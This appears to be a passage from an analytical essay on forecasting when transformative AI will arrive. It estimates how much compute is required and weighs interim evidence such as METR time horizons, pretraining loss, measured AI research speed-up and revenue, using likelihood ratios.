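| Date | Karnofsky's probability | Range he would find reasonable | Ratio between the ends of the range if there is no arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% | 1.8 |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | 3 |
| 2100 | two thirds | one third to 90% | 6.7 |

This constraint is weak. The last column shows that forty years without transformative AI would favour the most sceptical view he allows over the most confident one by only three to one.

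The bounds do exclude some views, though. The superforecasters' 3.75% by 2070 is far below his minimum of 25% by 2060, so the two cannot both be reasonable. The 50% ceiling for 2036 also excludes some confident views. For example, someone who thought AI would more likely than not automate all white-collar work before 2028 would find it hard to put transformative AI by 2036 below 50%.

In his dialogue, Yudkowsky faces the objection that he can't call the method uninformative and also say its dates are too late. He accepts this and separates the two claims. Cotra's estimate, taken on its own terms, "would tell us very little about AGI arrival times at all", and his belief that AGI would come sooner rests on his own model. Later developments have supported that belief. He expected researchers to look for routes that needed less compute than the one Cotra described, and Astral Codex Ten credits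 him with the right conclusion, though faster progress within deep learning, rather than a new paradigm, shortened the wait.

His more specific prediction did worse. He suspected that the exact GPT architecture, trained at Cotra's human-sized scale, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level people then imagined for GPT-4. Models have gone far past that level. He could fairly answer that developers changed the architecture and added reinforcement learning, so nobody ran the exact experiment. Vague conditions can therefore make a critic's prediction as hard to refute as a forecaster's.

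Cotra used the method to predict that larger training runs would drive progress and that spending on them would grow enormously. Both happened, so "no information" is too strong a verdict on the method. It is closer to the truth for the requirement distribution, because the biological comparisons have not been tested directly. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* highlights one of them, Cotra's assumption that machines are about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain. Trends in chips or spending cannot confirm that figure.

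### Slow to test is not unfalsifiable

A forecast is unfalsifiable if it is equally compatible with every outcome or can always be adjusted afterwards. Cotra's 2020 forecast is falsifiable. It gave a 92% chance that a sufficient training run would still be unaffordable at the end of 2030, so the arrival of transformative AI before then would count heavily against it. Epoch AI's 2023 forecast is also falsifiable, but if it is wrong, the evidence against it would build up over decades.

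The requirement distribution is harder to refute because it yields no observable predictions on its own. Testing it also requires a rate of algorithmic progress and an assumption about how long developers need to make use of enough compute. When a prediction fails, a forecaster can blame either of those and keep the distribution. Sometimes that is correct, as it was for Cotra's dates, but if a forecaster lengthens the allowed delay after every failed run, the distribution becomes unfalsifiable. Forecasters can prevent this by publishing the delay, the rate and the definition of success with the distribution, before the runs take place. They can also state what they expect models to do on the way to the target, so that others can score the forecasts years earlier.

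## Interim observations that would separate low from high requirements

A prediction about what models will do on the way to the target tests a requirement distribution only if people who disagree about the requirement also disagree about the prediction. Call a requirement low if it lies within two orders of magnitude of the largest run so far, in effective compute, and high if it lies five or more above it. Effective compute has lately grown about tenfold a year, so a low requirement means a wait of up to two years for enough compute and a high one means at least five. For an observation E,

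ratio = P(E | low requirement) / P(E | high requirement)

Forecasters have to state both probabilities before they see the result. Afterwards, almost anyone can find a reason why their view implied it.

Even odds between low and high requirements are a fair starting point. The largest training run of late 2026 is equivalent to roughly 1e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If we remove everything below that from the broad normal prior, 28% of the remaining probability is on low requirements and 33% is on high requirements, with the rest in between.

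An event with a large likelihood ratio can still be a poor test if it is unlikely to happen. Suppose low and high requirements start out equally likely, and a dramatic event has a 4% chance of happening if the requirement is low and 0.4% if it is high, a ratio of ten. A more ordinary event has chances of 80% and 40%, a ratio of two. The dramatic event probably won't happen, and its absence would be weak evidence, so learning whether it happened changes the probability of a low requirement by only 1.8 percentage points on average, compared with 20 points for the ordinary event.

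The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has used this idea to choose questions. In 2024 it published a method called conditional trees, for which it interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which nearer events would most change their minds about AI risk. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each possible answer, and the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 given that answer. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. In a companion project, the institute looked for questions that would bring worried and sceptical forecasters closer together, but even the best were expected to close only a small part of the gap. These studies concerned extinction, but the same procedure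 would work for compute requirements.

### Skill that carries over from short tasks to long ones

In the 2022 online dispute over the lifetime hypothesis, one participant proposed watching for models trained on short tasks that generalise to much longer ones with unexpectedly little further training.

This would be informative because training compute in Cotra's formula is proportional to the horizon H. If a model can learn to plan only from feedback that takes 12 days to arrive, H is about a million seconds, and the requirement is six orders of magnitude higher than if one-second feedback were enough. If the skill carries over by itself from training with one-second feedback, that extra compute is not needed.

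The participant who proposed the test admitted that it was hard to make precise, because people who expect a high requirement also expect some carry-over, and Cotra's model doesn't predict how much to expect at a given level of compute. A usable version has to specify the length of the training tasks, the length of the test tasks and the kind of work. For example, a forecaster could ask whether, by the end of 2027, a model trained on tasks of a day or less will complete half of a set of month-long projects that no program can grade.

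The evidence so far is mixed. The agents that Redwood Research ran in early 2026 did months' worth of useful work on software projects. Redwood argues that laboratories generally can't afford reinforcement learning on tasks that use as many resources as real projects, so the agents probably carried over much of this skill from smaller tasks. But when a computer can test the result, an agent can complete a year-long project as thousands of short repairs, without planning a year ahead.

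Models do worse when they can't work this way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One capability measure in Epoch AI's comparison showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of test. That focus would have mattered less if skills carried over freely from one kind of task to another.

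These results somewhat favour a high requirement, but a model could also fail such tests because its pretraining was too weak, and one more scale-up might fix that. Developers rarely publish how long their training tasks are, so outsiders can't check whether a model had little training on long tasks. If developers published those lengths, this would be the best test on the list.

### Time horizons

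METR's time horizons are the most widely used measure of progress toward long tasks. METR has skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which it succeeds half the time), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.8, a value chosen for illustration, the model's 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon.

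AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers who developed the measure, discusses what it means to say that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. It means the model succeeds about half the time on test tasks that take a skilled person that long. It doesn't mean the model works for five hours or could do half of anyone's job.

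METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of a later update, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Greenblatt's figures are similar, at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast that can be scored. In January she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative. However, the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range between her 20th and 80th percentiles. METR had too few very long tasks and had guessed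 some of the human completion times.

In November METR added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker where success depends on judgment.

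A forecaster can convert a horizon into a compute requirement by assuming a relationship between their growth rates. If both grow about tenfold a year, each order of magnitude of effective compute lengthens the horizon tenfold. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would then take 2.2 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and going to three working years would take 2.7. By this calculation, the requirement is near the low end even if a transformative model needs a horizon of years.

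The weak point is the assumption that progress on METR's tasks reflects progress on all work. Suppose a model makes errors at a constant rate, each fatal unless repaired, and repairs 90% of them. If it learns to repair 99%, its horizon becomes ten times longer, and if it could repair every error, its horizon would have no limit. Redwood Research thinks that on easily checked software tasks, each doubling of the horizon is already easier than the last. This could happen even if models made little progress on work where they can't see their mistakes. Redwood estimates that models' horizons are two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's tasks.

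*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the recent acceleration instead came from developers rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning until it used about as much compute as pretraining. This scale-up can happen only once, and by this account it would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year. Researchers may also be fixing the most common failures first and the rarer ones that spoil long tasks later, which would produce steady growth whether the compute requirement is low or high. Continued growth on checkable software tasks is therefore only slightly more likely if the requirement is low. Equally fast growth on tasks that need judgment would be much stronger evidence of a low requirement.

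### A tenfold larger run with the same methods

The most direct experiment would be to train one model with ten times the compute of another, keep everything else the same, and see how much more work the larger model can do. Suppose the share of tasks AI can readily perform rises from 20% to 100% across the effective FLOP gap, by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. The larger model's share should then be about 40 percentage points higher if the gap is two orders of magnitude, and about 13 points higher if it is six.

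Nobody has published this experiment at the frontier. The nearest substitute is the slope Ho and colleagues estimated from families of Llama models. By their figures, a training run ten times larger raises a model's capability score by 0.39, about as much as 1.3 years of algorithmic progress at the rate they measured. That is a useful estimate of benchmark gains, but it doesn't show what additional share of work the larger model would automate.

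The training runs of 2025 are weak evidence for lower returns to scale. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that larger runs and much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Both happened, but the record horizon, held by Claude Opus 4.5, was still under five hours in early 2026. This should have disappointed people who expected a low requirement more than people who expected a high one. Those who expected a low requirement could reply that developers were still learning to use the larger scale, and the stronger models of 2026 are consistent with that. However, developers also changed their methods in 2026, so the improvement doesn't show the effect of compute alone.

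It isn't entirely clear what holding methods fixed would mean. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 1e20 FLOP and 4 at 1e25. If that advantage grows steadily, it increases by a factor of about 1.3 with each order of magnitude. Scaling up the mixture-of-experts design tenfold, with no change in method, then gains as much as scaling up the older design thirteenfold. He asks AI companies to publish measurements of algorithmic progress in enough detail to show such effects. For the present question, it would be enough to test two sizes of one model, with matching post-training, on work that neither was trained for.

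### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training it to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. He proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next.

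OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Cunningham at METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This is good evidence that developers are gaining effective compute faster, but almost no evidence about how much they need. It could only be informative about that if someone had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nobody did. Epoch AI's Direct Approach does connect loss to transformative work, but only through the amount by which loss exceeds its irreducible floor. Nobody knows that floor for OpenAI's code, and Pachocki lists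 this among the problems with his proposal.

The acceleration may also be partly OpenAI catching up after an unusually slow period. Mowshowitz points out that the company's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for much of that time, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This explanation fits public statements by OpenAI's Greg Brockman. If it is right, the steep rate is a poor guide to later years. A change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens and the small size of the test set could also have distorted the curve.

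Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 illustrates. According to Lorica, he also warns that a limit on loss would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to find better ways to train models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could also game the measure. A model trained never to output the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

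Loss is more informative when compared with a measure of ability. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, but two capability indices, Epoch AI's ECI and METR's MCI, did not. If better prediction now adds less ability than it used to, the compute requirement is higher than the loss curve suggests. METR has proposed a different explanation, that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could then predict text much better than its predecessor and still gain less from reasoning at length. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this explanation as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. A developer could test it by giving models with different losses the same range of token budgets.

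### Measured speed-up of AI research

If the compute requirement is low, AI should already be taking over parts of AI research, and the effect should grow quickly. If it is high, AI may help a great deal with code, but its poor judgment should keep the overall gain to research small for years.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence on this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused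 perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The result surprised forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the increase plausibly due to AI automating the research. METR's interval extends well below two, so Cotra's reading is a judgement about the most likely value.

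The blogger nostalgebraist gives the best rival explanation in a comment on METR's report (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models did not speed up similarly until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement has roughly doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later. METR's figure for all developers combined, 1.4x, fits this account fairly well. METR suggests instead that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

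METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, even for researchers who saw it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updates strongly toward early automation of AI research because AI was already better at the work than he had realised and was improving faster. He adds that if more labour caused a doubling of speed, a shortage of compute for experiments does not strictly limit progress. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should conclude that progress comes more easily than it used to. Either way, effective compute should grow faster, but the speed-up is evidence of a low compute requirement only if AI caused it.

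Even a modest chance of a false finding can greatly weaken a measurement as evidence. Suppose a real AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7x by November 2026 had a 20% chance if the compute requirement is low and a 2% chance if it is high, a ratio of ten. Suppose also that an assessment like METR's would find a real speed-up 80% of the time, but would report one 15% of the time when there was none. The chance of that finding would then be 28% if the requirement is low (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.15) and 16% if it is high, which reduces the ratio to 1.7. If false findings occurred only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 3.1. A second assessment at another company, with less secrecy, would therefore be very useful.

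### Revenue

Revenue measures what customers will pay for, so developers can't raise it just by training for a benchmark. If the compute requirement is low, the leading company's revenue should keep multiplying until it is a noticeable share of the world's wages. If the requirement is high, revenue growth should slow once AI has taken over the work that is easy to check.

The figures so far look more like the first pattern. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years and passed $65 billion in 2026. Another tenfold increase would take it to $650 billion, slightly more than Davidson's estimate of the value of automating 1% of cognitive tasks. But revenue can reach that level long before AI can do the hardest work, so that increase would be only moderate evidence.

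Revenue also changes for reasons that have little to do with AI's ability. A company can earn more by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers, and customers can spend more as they learn to use a model that hasn't changed. Competition can cut prices, so that AI does more work for less money. Data on the amount of work and the revenue per unit of work would separate some of these effects, but companies rarely publish either.

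### How the AI Futures Project sets its requirement

The AI Futures Project uses three of these measures to estimate the effective compute needed for Automated Coder, its software engineering milestone, which comes before transformative AI. For each measure, the forecasters judge what value corresponds to the milestone, extrapolate the recent trend to that value, and take the effective compute at that point as their estimate.

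Their first model used time horizons, so they had to choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The AI Futures Project reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one. At his doubling time of four months, this brings the milestone forward by about six months. In August, the AI Futures Project conceded that the milestone might not correspond to any finite horizon, and that people disagree strongly about how quickly the trend will steepen.

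The forecasters now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Uplift starts at one when AI gives no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus one:

months to the milestone = d × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift at the milestone and d is the number of months uplift minus one takes to double. Kokotajlo's medians are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which put the milestone about 21 months away. If effective compute grows 10.7x a year, the requirement is 1.8 orders of magnitude above the August level.

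The estimate of present uplift is the weak input. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, probably an underestimate, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April, but people may overrate tools they enjoy using. With Kokotajlo's other values, the milestone is 33 months away if the uplift is 1.2x and 13 months away if it is 4x. The full model adds several factors to this formula, including faster growth in effective compute as AI takes over research.

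The forecasters relate the leading company's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, about what the index gains in a year, but they assume slower growth of five to seven times a year from now on. If the milestone corresponds to revenue of $1 trillion, a figure chosen here for illustration, revenue growing sixfold a year from $65 billion would reach it in about a year and a half.

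Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same answer "independently", but they are not independent enough for their agreement to justify much more confidence. The forecasters acknowledge that unconscious bias toward their existing views may have affected their choice of inputs. All three measures also depend heavily on how good AI is at software, and the model projects all of them along the same path of effective compute. If skill at checkable code is a poor guide to skill at harder work, all three methods will be wrong for the same reason.

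In November, Lifland and colleagues also conditioned directly on an observation, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x, their reading of METR's report. In those futures, the median arrival date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May. This is a sound use of Bayes' rule, but when so few simulated futures remain, the model itself is quite likely to be wrong, and the group went on to look for faults in it.

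### Benchmarks, employment and mathematics

A benchmark stops separating low from high requirements when models approach its maximum score. If a near-perfect score has a 99% chance when the requirement is low and a 95% chance when it is high, observing one gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.04. A benchmark could have been useful if scores were far from the maximum when forecasters stated their probabilities, but most benchmarks consist of short, gradable tasks on which forecasters with either view expected success.

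Employment statistics are weak evidence about the compute requirement because firms take years to reorganise. Low unemployment in 2026 was likely whether the requirement was low or high. A sudden collapse in office employment would be strong evidence for a low requirement, but direct tests of AI systems would almost certainly show the necessary abilities first.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 shocked people with very different views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who reacted to the year's proofs with one expletive repeated four times. But surprise doesn't make an event informative about the compute requirement. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 had a 5% chance with a low requirement and a 3% chance with a high one, it would astonish everyone, yet the likelihood ratio in favor of a low requirement would be only 1.7.

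The proof should have most surprised people who thought that solving long problems requires long-horizon training, because this problem had gone unsolved for more than 160 years. A defender of that view can answer that a proof-checker gives feedback on every step, so the training horizon can be short even when the problem is old. Consistent with this answer, Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which suggests that the model had first relied on a huge number of small, checkable steps. Alpöge also guided the search. A similar achievement in a field with no quick check, such as a research programme that produces results only after years of experiments, would separate the views much better.

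### Illustrative likelihood ratios

The probabilities in this table are illustrations, not measurements. Those for events that have already happened have the further weakness of hindsight.

| Observation | Chance if the requirement is low | Chance if it is high | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2027, models trained on tasks of a day or less complete half of a set of month-long projects that no program can grade | 40% | 8% | 5 | 0.65 |
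| A tenfold larger run with an unchanged recipe passes a test of office work that the smaller model failed | 50% | 15% | 3.3 | 0.59 |
| Time horizons on checkable software keep doubling every four months through 2027 | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss falls seven times faster in 2026 (happened) | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| METR's figures imply an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7x at a leading company by November 2026 (happened) | 28% | 16% | 1.7 | 0.86 |
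| The leading AI company's annualised revenue passes $300 billion by the end of 2027 | 58% | 34% | 1.7 | 0.64 |
| AI helps prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 (happened) | 5% | 3% | 1.7 | 0.98 |
| Models reach the maximum score on a benchmark of short exam questions (happened) | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 0.20 |
| US unemployment is still about 4% in November 2026 (happened) | 93% | 97% | 0.96 | 2.3 |

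Suppose revenue does pass $300 billion, and a forecaster combines this with METR's finding. From even odds, the finding alone raises the probability of a low requirement to 63%. If the forecaster treats the two observations as independent, their ratios multiply to 1.7 × 1.7, or about 2.9, and the probability rises to 75%.

But both observations could have the same cause, a rapid improvement in coding agents. Suppose this improvement has an 80% chance if the requirement is low and 40% if it is high. If it happens, METR's finding has a 34% chance and the revenue figure 70%. If it doesn't, their chances are 4.5% and 10%. These numbers reproduce the two rows of the table. The chance of seeing both is then

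low requirement: 0.8 × 0.34 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.045 × 0.10 = 0.191

high requirement: 0.4 × 0.34 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.045 × 0.10 = 0.098

The correct ratio is 0.191 / 0.098, or 1.95, which gives a 66% probability of a low requirement. After METR's finding, the revenue figure raises that probability by three percentage points, rather than the twelve that multiplying the ratios would give.

The error grows with every further measure of the same thing. Multiplying the ratios from five such observations, each 1.7, would raise the probability to about 93%. But together they can at most establish that coding agents improved rapidly, which is only twice as likely if the requirement is low as if it is high, so the probability can't rise above 67%.
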